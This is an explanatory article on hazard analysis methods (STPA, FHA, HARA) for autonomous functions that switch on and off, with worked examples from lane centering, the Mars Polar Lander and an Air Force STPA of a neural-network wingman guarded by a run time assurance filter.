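# Hazard analysis of learned autonomous functions, from activation to deactivation

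## What is a hazard analysis, and why does it matter that a function can be switched on and off?

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways in which a system could cause harm. Engineers usually begin it before the system goes into service, while they can still change the design cheaply. They use the results to write requirements, choose safeguards and plan tests. Makers of aircraft, cars, medical devices and chemical plants carry out some version of it.

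Some functions that engineers now analyse run only part of the time. A driver turns on a lane-centering feature on the motorway and turns it off at the exit. A test pilot hands control of an aircraft to a neural network for a few minutes of formation flight and then takes it back. For a function like this, the analyst has to decide when its safety requirements begin to apply and when they stop, a question that hardly arises for a bridge or a brake pipe.

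### Loss, hazard and safety constraint

In their handbook on system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a loss as any outcome that a system's stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death, a wrecked vehicle or a failed mission. Some sources call this an "accident". A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions in its surroundings. A safety constraint is a condition that the system must meet to prevent a hazard.

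For two aircraft in the same airspace, the loss is a collision that kills the people on board, and the hazard is that the aircraft fly closer together than the minimum separation. The safety constraint is the reverse of the hazard: aircraft must keep at least the minimum separation. A further constraint usually covers the case where the hazard arises anyway. In this example, something must detect the violation and prevent the collision. Two aircraft can violate the minimum without colliding. Whether they collide depends on headings, cloud and luck, which the designers do not control, so it helps to distinguish the hazard from the loss.

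Leveson and Thomas use the word "hazard" only for states that the system should never enter. An aircraft in flight might crash, but flight is not a hazard, because nobody wants to prevent it. They also exclude broken parts. Brake failure, for example, can cause a hazard, which is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground. An analyst who starts from broken parts will tend to miss hazards that arise when every part is working.

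### The four steps of STPA

Nancy Leveson of MIT published STPA in the early 2010s to also cover accidents in which every part works as specified but the parts interact badly. *STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024) gives the example of a driverless vehicle that travels at 30 km/h in an area closed to people, a speed its designers consider safe. Bad weather then makes the road slippery, the braking distance grows, and the vehicle hits something although no component has failed.

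To define the purpose and boundary of the analysis, the analyst lists the losses, hazards and constraints, and decides what belongs to the system. Leveson and Thomas recommend drawing the boundary around the parts that the designers have some control over. For a nuclear power plant, the boundary includes a release of radioactive material but not the wind that carries it towards a town. They suggest listing no more than about seven to ten hazards at this stage and noting the losses each can lead to.

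The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what. A controller is anything that makes decisions to direct a process, such as a pilot, a computer or air traffic control. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. In the handbook's main example, a flight crew commands a brake computer, the computer commands the wheel brakes, and signals such as wheel speed and weight on the wheels travel back up. An arrow shows only that a channel exists, not that the recipient obeys the command or that the feedback is correct.

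The analyst includes a process model in each controller, which is the controller's representation of the process and the basis for its commands. This is a mental model in a person and a set of stored values, such as "aircraft on the ground: yes", in conventional software. Feedback keeps the process model up to date. If the model becomes inaccurate, the controller can issue a command that is consistent with the model but wrong for the actual situation.

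The standard illustration is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which Thomas (2024) describes in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*. The lander deployed its legs during the descent, as planned. The movement shook the footpad sensors, within their design limits, and they sent a brief touchdown signal. The computer's process model then held the value "landed" while the craft was still in the air, so the computer shut down the descent engines, as its specification required. The lander fell to the surface at about 80 km/h. According to Leveson and Thomas, the software was not supposed to be running at that point, but its engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. They suggest this may be why nobody had written a requirement about false signals from the legs.

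**Unsafe control actions.** In the third step the analyst goes through every command in the diagram and looks for contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. The context does most of the work: braking is what everyone wants after landing and a serious danger during takeoff. A command can be unsafe because

- the controller does not give it,
- the controller gives it,
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, or
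- it stops too soon or lasts too long (for commands that have a duration).

Leveson and Thomas call this set provably complete. The completeness applies only to the forms a wrong command can take, so the analyst still has to think of the contexts.

Lane centering in cars is a good example. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018) contains the tables from a study by the Volpe center, a US government transport research institute, for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the country's road safety agency. Lane centering steers continuously to hold the car on a reference path within its lane, while lane keep assist, as NHTSA explains, steers only as the car nears the lane's edges. The study covers a generic system, but suppose that in a particular car a trained neural network turns camera images into the steering command. The row for that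 command would then read as follows.

| Command | Not given | Given | Too early or too late | Stopped too soon or held too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer in a given direction | The car has drifted off the path and no correction comes, so it leaves the lane | The command steers the car away from the path, so it leaves the lane | Too late: the correction is insufficient. Too early: the correction is excessive | Too soon: the car does not get back to the path. Too long: it overshoots |

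The row would be the same for hand-written code as for the network, because it describes the command and the situation, not how the controller arrived at the command. NHTSA used a finer grid, with separate columns for too much and too little steering, which the handbook treats as varieties of "given". The analyst negates each cell to get a constraint on the controller, for instance that it must not command steering away from the reference path. The analyst fills in the cell even if the car has a safeguard against the error, because STPA is a worst-case method and the safeguard might fail.

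The last step is to identify **loss scenarios**, which explain why the controller might give the unsafe command or why a safe command might not take effect. In one of the handbook's scenarios, an aircraft lands on a wet runway with its automatic brakes armed. The wheels hydroplane and turn too slowly, so the brake computer receives no touchdown indication. It does not brake because its process model stays at "in flight".

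Thomas has since proposed a more formal way to build scenarios, which separates cases where the controller had correct feedback from cases where the feedback was wrong. For the Mars lander, the analyst would ask why the computer might cut the engines even though the sensors correctly showed that the lander was in the air. That question leads quickly to the rule that the software must not shut down the engines without an active landing indication. The real software lacked this rule, and the project's safety assessment, which relied on methods that start from failures, missed it. Thomas worked the example long after the crash, so it illustrates the procedure but is weak evidence that an analyst would have found the rule in time.

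### Functional hazard assessment and HARA

Hazard analysis in aviation starts with a functional hazard assessment (FHA). The analyst lists what the aircraft and its systems are supposed to do, then works out how each function could fail or malfunction, alone and in combination with related functions. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for makers of transport aircraft, places this work early in a project, before the detailed safety assessment. The FHA produces a list of failure conditions graded by severity, which determines the safety objectives for the design and how much further analysis each system needs.

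Carmakers use hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which is part of ISO 26262, the industry's safety standard for electrical and electronic systems. Starting from a description of the system's scope and functions, analysts identify hazards, place them in driving situations and grade each combination by its severity, how often the situation occurs and how well people could control it. They then set safety goals and, with further analysis of causes, derive detailed requirements from them. NHTSA's study of lane centering identified five vehicle-level hazards and produced 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional ones. ISO 26262 does not prescribe how to find hazards, so engineers can combine HARA with STPA, which the study used for part of that work.

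Analysts still disagree about where to start. Leveson and Thomas warn against starting with deviations from specified functions, because the specification may be wrong, as it was for the lander. The contrast is less sharp in practice than in their handbook. The FAA counts mistakes in requirements among the errors that can contribute to a failure condition, and it wants assessors to consider how a normally working system responds to abnormal surroundings.

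### Learned components

All of these methods were developed for systems whose behaviour somebody had written down. A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data or in simulation. Its developers choose an architecture, a set of examples or a simulated task, and a measure of success. An algorithm then adjusts the component's internal numbers, often millions of them, until the outputs score well, so nobody writes the rule that connects, for example, a camera image to a steering angle.

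An engineer can read the rule for automatic brakes, which is that the computer brakes when the wheels indicate a landing, and can see without testing that a flooded runway might defeat it. A trained steering network has no such rule to read. An engineer can inspect all of the network's numbers but cannot tell from them what it will do when fresh tar crosses the old lane markings.

For learned functions, the problems with STPA start in its fourth step. The handbook traces a bad decision to a flawed specification of the control algorithm, a faulty implementation of it, or an outdated specification, and all three presuppose a specified algorithm. The process model is also harder to use. In conventional software it has named variables, so an analyst can ask what happens if "landed" is wrong. A network may have no equivalent of "landed", or may have one that nobody has located.

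The on-off switch matters more when engineers cannot determine how a component will behave in every condition. One remedy is to let the component act only in conditions where they have good evidence of how it behaves, and to take control away when those conditions end. This remedy depends on switching the component on and off at the right times.

### The states of a switchable function

A switchable function moves through a cycle of states. While it is **off**, it has no authority over the vehicle. It becomes **available** when its activation conditions hold, which are the conditions the system and its surroundings must meet before anyone may switch it on. While it is **active**, its commands move the vehicle. When a person wants control back or the function reaches a limit, it begins **handing back** control to a person. If the function cannot continue and nobody takes over, it needs a **fallback**,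 such as slowing down and stopping. The function returns to off after the handover or fallback is complete.

Functions differ in how they move from activation to deactivation. The crew arms an aircraft's automatic brakes before landing, but the brakes act only after the wheels touch the runway, so they are idle for most of the time they are switched on. Driving functions differ mostly in how they return control to the driver. On the scale of automation levels that NHTSA adopted from the engineering society SAE, a driver using a Level 2 system must watch the road at all times. With a Level 3 system, the driver may look away but must be ready to take over on notice, so the handover needs a warning and some time.

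The activation conditions for a driving function normally include its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the function is designed to work. A Level 4 vehicle drives itself only under the conditions its domain specifies, while a Level 5 vehicle drives itself under all conditions. Berger's worked example, an autonomous machine that carries goods around an industrial site, has something close to an operational design domain. The machine drives outdoors at 20 to 30 km/h, in Nordic conditions, on routes laid out for trucks. Because the domain describes the world rather than the function's state, a car may be inside the domain while the function is off. The function may also be active when freezing rain takes the car out of the domain, and it then has to hand back control or fall back.

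Every change of state begins with a command from a person or a system, and that command can be unsafe in the same ways as a steering command. The lane-centering study supports this, because five of the six commands NHTSA examined concern who is in control and only one steers the car.

| Command | Who gives it | Unsafe to give when | Unsafe to withhold when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the switch to enable | Driver | The system is already enabled | The system is disabled |
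| Engage | Lane-centering system | Neither the driver nor another vehicle system has asked for it | The driver or another vehicle system has asked for it |
| Press the switch to disable | Driver | The system is already disabled | The system is enabled |
| Disengage or suspend | Lane-centering system | The driver is not paying attention, or is attentive and nobody has asked for it | The driver or another vehicle system has asked for it |
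| Resume steering | Driver | Never | The system is disabled |

In most of these entries, the hazard is either that nobody is steering or that the system interferes with a driver who is. The switch entries make sense if one button toggles the system, because pressing "enable" when the system is already on would then turn it off instead of doing nothing, and the driver would believe it was still on.

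A driver who isn't watching the road might tell the system to disengage, perhaps by knocking the switch by accident. NHTSA marks both responses as hazardous. If the system stays on, it impedes the driver, and if it disengages, the car may have no steering input. The designers therefore have to change what happens before the system responds, for example by having it get the driver's attention.

The same document also shows that the hazard can depend on whether the driver believes the system is on. Alongside STPA, the analysts ran a hazard and operability study, applying prompts such as "does not" or "intermittently" to each function. In that study, a system that fails to activate on the driver's request counts as "not hazardous", but in the STPA tables the same event leads to an absence of steering input. The difference is probably that the study assumes a driver who knows the system is off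 and keeps steering, while the STPA tables assume one who has pressed the button, relaxed and stopped steering.

Switching a function off is not inherently safer than switching it on. Leveson and Thomas analyse the crew's command to power off an aircraft's brake computer. It is unsafe to leave the computer on when the brakes behave abnormally, but also to turn it off when the brakes work normally and the aircraft needs its anti-skid function, or before automatic braking has finished.

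### Where to draw the boundary

A hazard analysis needs limits, because nobody can analyse everything that might happen to a vehicle in its lifetime. Berger suggests narrowing the analysis by leaving out maintenance, restart and shut-down, or giving them their own STPA; by reducing the number of vehicles and people; or by considering only some operating conditions, such as dry daylight. Berger also warns that taking a case out of its context can make the analysis invalid. The team should therefore make these decisions consciously, with help from people who know the system, and write them down.

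Aviation rules have similar limits. The FAA applies its system safety requirement to an aircraft in service, which includes taxiing, boarding and line maintenance, but not to shop maintenance or storage. A mechanic in the workshop can still get an electric shock from the aircraft, but someone else is responsible for protecting the mechanic, under other rules.

The obvious way to limit the analysis of a switchable function is to cover only its active period, from activation to deactivation. This limit is easy to state and keeps the analysis to the time when the function's commands reach the vehicle, but it divides the commands in the table above. It leaves out the decision to engage the function and the time after disengagement when the driver has not yet taken hold of the wheel. Every hazard left out must be covered elsewhere, whether by a second analysis, the team responsible for the driver's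 display, or an operating procedure, and whoever is responsible for covering it must know about it.

Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Apparently nobody had considered the ferries that carry cars to and from the state's many coastal islands, where drivers turn their engines off. The devices worked as intended when the ferries moved, and the cars would not start when they reached port. The ferry system came to a standstill until its operators could find enough tow trucks.

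## What does an analysis limited to the time between activation and deactivation contain?

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) is an STPA that covers exactly the period between activation and deactivation. It analyses a hypothetical flight test, named "Have Leash", in which a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a lead aircraft flown by a person. Pilots call this manoeuvre a rejoin. The team, led from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, did the analysis before the system was built, to get requirements for its design.

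The developers would train the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in simulation, often millions of times, and adjusts itself to favour those that earn a reward. A safety filter sits between the network and the aircraft. It is a form of run time assurance, a separate mechanism that monitors a controller during operation and corrects or replaces its commands. The filter is meant to keep the wingman a minimum distance from the lead and inside a geofence, a boundary drawn on the map of the test range. Hobbs and colleagues describe their paper as the first STPA of a neural network controller inside a run time assurance system.

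The wingman would be either the X-62 VISTA (a modified two-seat F-16) or a Learjet operated by Calspan. Both can imitate the handling of other aircraft, and both carry an envelope monitor. The monitor tracks values such as airspeed, roll angle and angle of attack, and gives control to a human pilot when one passes its limit.

### Who switches the system on and off

Human pilots take off in both aircraft and fly them to the range. The wingman stands in for an unmanned aircraft but carries at least two people, including a safety pilot and a test engineer. The safety pilot also flies it between test points, the separate planned manoeuvres of a flight test. The test engineer, who may also be a pilot, selects a test point and activates the network and filter together. When the test point is complete, the engineer deactivates them and the safety pilot resumes control.

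A rejoin succeeds when the wingman has stayed close enough to a chosen position behind the lead for a minimum time. Success does not switch the network off, so it would keep holding formation until the engineer switched it off.

Only the engineer can start an active period, but it can end in several ways. The safety pilot can take control at any moment, and the envelope monitor can hand control to the safety pilot automatically. Loss of the filter's output also returns control to the safety pilot. The control room and the lead pilot can call off the test by radio. Hobbs and colleagues give the wingman's safety pilot final authority over safety.

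The sentence that sets the scope is garbled. It begins with the time from activation to deactivation, then runs into a description of the envelope monitor's function. It most likely means that the analysis covers the time when the network and filter are on, while the monitor checks for violations and for the safety pilot's signal. One of the paper's assumptions uses a longer window, from the wingman's arrival on the range until a pilot commands it to leave. That window includes the minutes between test points, when the safety pilot flies back to a starting position, but the stated scope does not.

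### Operating assumptions

The analysis depends on a long list of assumptions about the flight:

- Flights take place between dawn and dusk, in weather good enough to fly by sight.
- There is no other traffic nearby, except perhaps a photo aircraft at a safe distance.
- A minimum and a maximum altitude rule out a collision with the ground.
- Only two aircraft fly in the formation, and the lead keeps close to a planned manoeuvre.
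- Nobody is trying to interfere with the test.
- The team has run every scenario in simulation beforehand.
- A safety pilot is on board the wingman and ready to take over.

Some of these assumptions are in effect instructions to the safety pilot. If another aircraft comes close, for example, the safety pilot has to take control until it has gone. Hobbs and colleagues accept elsewhere that private aircraft may be in the same airspace and out of radio contact, so the traffic assumption holds only if somebody sees the intruder in time. In all other unforeseen conditions, the pilots also take over and end the test, and Hobbs and colleagues expect the pilots or the ground crew to notice when this is necessary. The analysis contains little to support that expectation apart from a requirement to train flight crews to recognise unsafe situations.

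The plan reduces the risk of the early flights. At first, the lead can be a computer simulation or a person in a ground simulator, sending a false position to the real wingman. If collision avoidance failed, there would be no real lead aircraft for the wingman to hit. For some tests of the filter, a scripted controller would replace the network.

### Five losses and six hazards

The losses, which Hobbs and colleagues call accidents, are

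- death or injury,
- damage to property on the ground,
- damage to or destruction of an aircraft,
- the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and
- failure to achieve the mission's goals.

A failed mission counts partly for safety, because a crew would have to repeat the flight test and face the same risks again.

| Hazard | Losses it can lead to | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft violates minimum separation from other aircraft or terrain | People, ground property, aircraft | Earlier studies of manned and unmanned aircraft flying together |
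| The aircraft loses control | People, ground property, aircraft | The same studies |
| The aircraft leaves its allowed airspace | People, ground property, aircraft, airspace | The same studies |
| The aircraft manoeuvres too aggressively for its pilot or structure | People, ground property, aircraft | A "do no harm" rule for an automatic system that prevents crashes into the ground |
| The aircraft does not keep its data until someone can offload it | Mission | New |
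| The aircraft does not execute the planned operations | Mission | New |

Terrain appears in the list even though the altitude limits are supposed to rule it out, which fits the worst-case approach of STPA.

Because the two new hazards include "does not execute the planned operations", the analysis also treats an unnecessary switch-off as an unsafe control action. If the list contained only physical dangers, the designers could hand control to the pilot at the slightest doubt, and the analysis would not count it as unsafe. The tables include two cases of unnecessary switch-off, one in which sensor noise trips the envelope monitor although the aircraft is within its limits, and one in which a safety pilot who does not know the limits well takes over too early. The analysis gives no rule for weighing lost data against a greater chance of collision, so whoever sets the monitor's thresholds will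 have to decide.

### Soft constraints

The team also needed a category for conditions that are desirable but that no mechanism strictly enforces. They named these soft safety constraints. A wingman that crosses the lead's jet wash, the turbulent air behind its engines, may come to no harm if it passes through quickly. If it stays there, it may suffer wear or lose control. There are four soft constraints:

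- **Tail to nose.** Within 500 feet of the lead, measured horizontally, the wingman's nose should be at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail.
- **Altitude.** Within 500 feet, the wingman should fly no higher than the lead, so that the safety pilot can see it.
- **Smooth flight.** Between 100 and 300 feet, the wingman should avoid abrupt movements towards the lead and should close at less than 10 feet per second.
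- **Jet wash.** The wingman should stay 50 feet away from the line that the lead has flown in the past 60 seconds.

The tail-to-nose gap is the horizontal distance between the two aircraft's reference points, times the cosine of the wingman's angle off the lead's tail, minus the combined length of the parts of the two aircraft that lie between those points. If that length is 50 feet, the gap at a distance of 200 feet and an angle of 45 degrees is about 91 feet, which is acceptable. At the same distance and an angle of 70 degrees, the gap is about 18 feet, and the wingman is too far forward.

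Hobbs and colleagues call their model of jet wash an oversimplification. The printed formula for smooth flight is also incomplete because it omits the limit of 10 feet per second against which the speed should be compared.

Developers would use the soft constraints as penalties when they train the network. The filter does not use them in flight, and the safety pilot decides whether a violation has gone on long enough to justify taking over. The requirements do not define losing sight of the lead "for too long" in seconds, so engineers could not build an alarm from them as written. The tail-to-nose and altitude constraints also help the safety pilot see the lead, so a network that violates them makes its other mistakes harder for the pilot to catch.

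### Common cause scenarios

In interviews, stakeholders raised some concerns that were hard to classify as either hazards or causes of hazards. For each one, the team asked, "could this cause something already on the hazard list?" If it could, they filed it as a "common cause scenario". Loss of GPS is one such scenario because it can lead the wingman too close to the lead or out of its airspace.

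The team collected 14 hazards before the detailed analysis began. Seven cover aircraft on a collision course or failing to detect one, a wingman that surprises the lead or forces it off its path, jet wash, icing and similar conditions, and departures from the flight plan. Four concern lost or degraded GPS, data links, communications and sensors. Another is a pilot who is distracted, overloaded, disoriented or unconscious. In the last two, a malicious actor takes over the aircraft or gains access to its data.

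The question helps keep a hazard list short, but it does not cleanly separate hazards from scenarios. Loss of control can cause a violation of minimum separation, so by this test it would be a scenario, yet it is the second hazard on the list. The data thief scenario also fits poorly. Hobbs and colleagues link it to the failure to execute planned operations, although someone could copy the data without disrupting those operations. It would probably have fit better under a separate loss for disclosure of secret information. None of the 14 scenarios is about switching the system on or off.

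### From the network to the airframe

A command takes the following path during the active period.

1. The network reads the position and motion of both aircraft and outputs the pitch, roll, speed and yaw that it wants.
2. The filter checks this command against the minimum separation and the geofence. It passes a safe command unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the closest safe command.
3. The control selector receives the filtered command. It also receives commands from the safety pilot, who has to supply them continuously as a backup. The envelope monitor determines which of the two the selector sends on.
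4. The airframe responds, and its sensors report the new state to the network, the filter, the monitor, the crew and a data recorder.

If the network commands a turn that would take the wingman too close to the lead, the filter substitutes a shallower turn and the selector passes it on. If the aircraft still rolls past the monitor's limit, the monitor switches the selector to the safety pilot's commands.

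The required response depends on whether the network or the filter fails to send output. When the network sends nothing, the filter uses the last command it received, or continues the current manoeuvre if it never received one. The pilot gets a warning, but the system stays active without a working network, and Hobbs and colleagues set no time limit on this. When the filter sends nothing, the selector switches to the safety pilot. This difference makes sense if safety depends on the filter, but it means that a failure of the learned component does not by itself end the active period.

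Faults in the selector and the monitor also send control to the safety pilot. The tables do not cover the case where the monitor hands over to a pilot who cannot fly at that moment. A violent manoeuvre could both trip the monitor and make the pilot lose consciousness, and the analysis already has two entries for this, one as a hazard and one as a common cause scenario. For pilot impairment, the analysis requires pilots to check their own health before the flight and to end the test early if in doubt.

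### What the analysis found about switching

While working through the signals, the team realised that the system needs a check before each test point. The wingman has to start far enough from the geofence that the filter can still prevent a violation, and far enough from the lead to satisfy the separation limit. After debating whether the filter or the crew's interface should make this check, the team chose the interface so that the pilot gets an answer before any setting reaches the filter.

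The check the team describes concerns distance, but a useful check would also have to include speed and direction. Their explanation of the filter includes the case of a wingman that is exactly at the minimum distance and closing too fast for any command to avert a collision. The team also recorded the assumption that changes to the geofence during a flight take effect only while the safety pilot is flying.

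The crew can switch the filter off and on separately from the network. If they turn it off in flight and turn it back on when the wingman is already too close to the lead or outside the geofence, the filter may be unable to find a safe command. Hobbs and colleagues require the interface to check for existing violations while the filter is off and to alert the crew before they turn it on. The interface only has to alert them, so they can still turn the filter on.

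It is unclear what the selector receives while the filter is off. The network's commands might pass through uncorrected, or they might stop, in which case the selector would switch to the pilot. The scope treats the network and filter as one system with one activation, which is not accurate if the filter has a separate switch.

The filter can be switched off in the middle of an avoidance manoeuvre if its own commands take the aircraft past a limit of the envelope monitor, which would then hand control to the safety pilot. The tables list a lost test and harm to the pilot or aircraft as results. They do not mention loss of separation, although the pilot could receive the aircraft while the filter was steering it away from the lead. The remedy is to design the filter to work inside the monitor's limits, but how much margin this needs was still an open question.

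The monitor tells the pilot whether it is "engaged" or "disengaged". Hobbs and colleagues reason that a false "engaged" may lead the pilot to try to take control unnecessarily, and that a false "disengaged" may leave the pilot unaware that the aircraft needs flying. Whether this reasoning is right depends on what "engaged" means.

| Meaning of "engaged" | Display falsely shows "engaged" | Display falsely shows "disengaged" | Does it match the paper? |
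|---|---|---|---|
| The network and filter are flying | The pilot leaves the controls alone, and nobody is flying | The pilot tries to fly while the network is flying | No, the consequences are reversed |
| The monitor has stepped in and given control to the pilot | The pilot tries to fly while the network is flying | The pilot does not know that the aircraft needs flying | Yes |

The reasoning is consistent only if "engaged" means that the monitor has stepped in. The paper's next entry, for a status that does not appear at all, also fits this meaning. But most people would expect the word to describe the autonomous system, as "engage" does in NHTSA's study of lane centering. A designer who read it that way would protect against the wrong error first. The requirement would not correct the misunderstanding, since it calls only for the correct status, an effort to fix any error, and a contingency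 plan.

### The missing tables for on and off

The appendix has tables for the commands from the network, the filter, the selector, the safety pilot and the envelope monitor, for the airframe's sensor reports, and for the monitor's status message. It has no table for the signal the crew use to turn the filter on or off, or for the signal the safety pilot uses to request control from the monitor. Turning the filter back on too late appears only as a possible cause in the filter's table.

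The command to activate the network was lost at an earlier stage. It passes through the crew's interface, which Hobbs and colleagues left out of the control diagram to keep the diagram simple. The procedure therefore did not examine this command or the engineer's command that ends the active period. The tables do cover the automatic end of the period, with entries for what happens if the monitor switches to the pilot without cause, too early, too late or not at all.

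The paper describes its appendix as work in progress, and the level of detail is uneven. The appendix has 42 numbered requirements for what the lead aircraft sends to the wingman, many of them nearly identical, and 44 for everything inside the wingman. The gap would not have been hard to fill. The entries below are illustrations and do not come from the paper.

| Command | Not given | Given | Too early or too late |
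|---|---|---|---|
| Activate the network and filter | The safety pilot believes the network is flying and stops paying attention to the controls | The wingman is closing on the lead too fast for the filter to stop it | Too early: the safety pilot is still positioning the aircraft. Too late: the lead has already begun its planned turn |
| Deactivate the network and filter | Another aircraft approaches and the network does not react to it | The filter is steering away from the lead, or the safety pilot is not ready | Too early: the test yields no data. Too late: the pilot has no room left to recover |

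### What the scope leaves out

The analysis excludes take-off, the flight to the range, the return and the landing. Human pilots fly these phases, presumably under the aircraft's existing procedures. The safety pilot also covers the time between test points. Hobbs and colleagues leave out the airspace management agencies that the ground station coordinates with. They say that an operational system would need a wider analysis than a flight test with a safety pilot.

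The network's training is a less clear case because it happens long before activation, but the analysis mentions it as a cause. The network might give an unsafe command because its training ignored the safety constraints. The remedy is to penalize violations during training, use the filter during training, or both. Other requirements also apply before the flight, such as calibrating instruments, setting clocks and briefing the crew. In practice, then, the analysis is limited to hazards that occur between activation and deactivation, but it includes causes that arise earlier.

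The analysis does not cover training as a process with its own controllers and feedback. The control diagram leaves out the people who choose the simulator, write the reward and decide that the network is ready to fly. The paper also doesn't assign those decisions to another analysis, so it is unclear who would look for hazards in them.

### Have Raider, the conventional predecessor

The Air Force had already tested a rejoin controller whose software followed conventional control theory, in a project called Have Raider. *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* (Montes, 2016), a doctoral thesis that Leveson supervised at MIT, compares an STPA of that project with the safety plan its student test team wrote in the usual way. The thesis refers to Have Raider only as the wingman project.

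| | Have Raider | Have Leash |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Conventional software | Neural network |
| Time covered | The whole sortie, including transitions between test points | Activation to deactivation |
| Protection against collision | Safety pilot | Filter, with the safety pilot as backup |
| Losses and hazards | 6 losses, 4 hazards | 5 losses, 6 hazards |
| On and off commands | In the control diagram | Mostly absent from the diagram |
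| Published detail | 392 unsafe control actions counted but withheld; safety measures published | Tables with 86 numbered requirements |

According to Hobbs and colleagues, the automatic collision avoidance system on the Have Raider aircraft only recorded when it would have acted. The four hazards were too little separation between aircraft, flying towards the ground beyond set limits, loss of stable flight, and leaving the test area. These would apply equally to a neural network, so the type of controller made little difference to this part of the analysis.

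The wider time span made a difference. Montes noted that the data link between the aircraft might drop out if ground crews mounted the link's pods on opposite wings, and so required crews to mount them on the same side of both aircraft. The danger would arise in formation flight, but its cause would be a decision made on the ground before take-off. An analyst who looked only at the active period could find this cause by tracing the lost signal backwards, but would have no particular reason to examine the ground crew's work.

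Switching also received more attention. One pilot flew the wingman to its starting position and engaged the autonomy with a push button. A second, the safety pilot, could disengage it by touching the flight controls. The control diagram lists engaging and disengaging the test mode as a separate command. The details are secret, so nobody outside the project can check how well Montes analysed switching, but several of the published procedures concern it. The crew must confirm the autonomy mode aloud before each test point and follow a standard exchange when they transfer control. An emergency mode gives the other pilot full authority if the safety pilot is incapacitated after an accident, a case that the Have Leash tables leave unresolved.

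The STPA plan covered more than the students' conventional plan, which named one hazard, a mid-air collision, with three causes. The STPA plan had 46 preventive procedures, 28 of which had no counterpart in the students' plan. One dealt with a control panel on which a pilot could easily leave out a digit and so reduce the vertical gap between the aircraft to a tenth of the intended distance. The STPA plan lacked only one measure from the students' plan, a minimum height above the ground.

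The extra findings took about 60 hours of work, compared with 10, although Montes estimated that an experienced team would need about 40. Some of the improvement may come from the additional time. Eight Air Force testers then compared the two documents, and seven found the STPA version more informative. All three respondents who had worked on the students' plan preferred the STPA version. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the group was small and knew that Montes, who briefed them on the method for an hour, had written that version.

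### After 2022

Hobbs and colleagues planned to use their results in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A year later, four of them co-wrote *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023), which applied assurance arguments to the US military's airworthiness criteria for a neural network controller with a safety filter. They argue that such networks may be impossible to certify under those criteria, but a filter is meant to keep the aircraft safe whether or not anyone can fully verify the network.

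Engineers then tested parts of the design separately. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulated X-62 that a neural network flies towards another aircraft until a filter makes it evade. A filter flew on the real X-62 in September 2024. According to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), it completed all 14 test points, including some in which pilots tried to break the safety limits. These flights are good evidence that such a filter can work on a fighter aircraft, but the filter was correcting a human pilot's commands, not a network's.

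Learned controllers have flown as well. In *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, Bowers and Thomas (2024) report using STPA before a July 2023 test in which reinforcement-learning agents flew the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft. On the X-62, AI agents flew air combat manoeuvres against simulated opponents on 12 flights in December 2022, according to the aviation news site The Aviationist. In a later project, Have Remy, which Lockheed Martin announced in February 2026, agents flew missile-evasion manoeuvres over more than 100 test points. None of these flights was the rejoin that Hobbs and colleagues analysed. The X-62 still carries test pilots who can disengage the agent.

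## How do aviation and automotive methods treat a function that is active only some of the time?

STPA lists unsafe commands but does not grade them. Functional hazard assessment (FHA) and HARA grade every hazard, and the grade determines how reliable the design has to be. If a function runs for only a few minutes, the result can depend on how the analyst counts the time when it is off.

### Functional hazard assessment

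Makers of civil aircraft usually follow ARP4761A, a recommended practice that SAE published in December 2023. The analyst fills in a table, first for the whole aircraft and then for each system. Every row gives a function, a way in which it can go wrong (the failure condition), the phase of flight, the effect and a severity class. The class sets a target for how rarely the failure condition may occur. The FAA uses five classes for transport aircraft:

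| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ (no calculation required) |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or death or serious injury of a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
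| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

The targets are orders of magnitude, and the FAA may accept a calculated value of up to twice the target for a major failure condition and up to three times the target for a hazardous or catastrophic one. A single failure must also not cause a catastrophic failure condition. The probabilities cover failures of parts. Testing cannot rule out design mistakes in complex systems, so the severity class also determines how rigorous the development process must be.

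Suppose a function flies an airliner for the last three minutes before touchdown. Its FHA might contain these rows, which are illustrations and not taken from a real assessment:

| Failure condition | Phase | Effect | Plausible class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss while active, with a warning | Final approach | The crew takes over and lands or climbs away | Major |
| Wrong output while active | Just above the runway | The aircraft hits the ground | Catastrophic |
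| Activation without a command | Just after take-off | The aircraft stops climbing until the crew disconnects the function | Hazardous |
| Failure to disengage | Abandoned landing | The crew struggles with the function for control near the ground | Hazardous |
| Disengagement that nobody notices | Final approach | Nobody is flying the aircraft | Catastrophic |

Activation without a command happens when the function should be off, and an unnoticed disengagement causes harm after the function has stopped. An FHA can find both because the analyst examines the phases of the flight, not just the period when the function is active.

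A loss with a warning differs from an unnoticed disengagement only in that the crew is told. If a loss without a warning would be catastrophic, the probability of losing the function and its warning together has to meet the 10⁻⁹ target. A function that is lost once in 10,000 flight hours would then need a warning that works in all but one of every 100,000 losses, or better. The FAA also classes the loss of the warning alone as major, unless the manufacturer can show otherwise.

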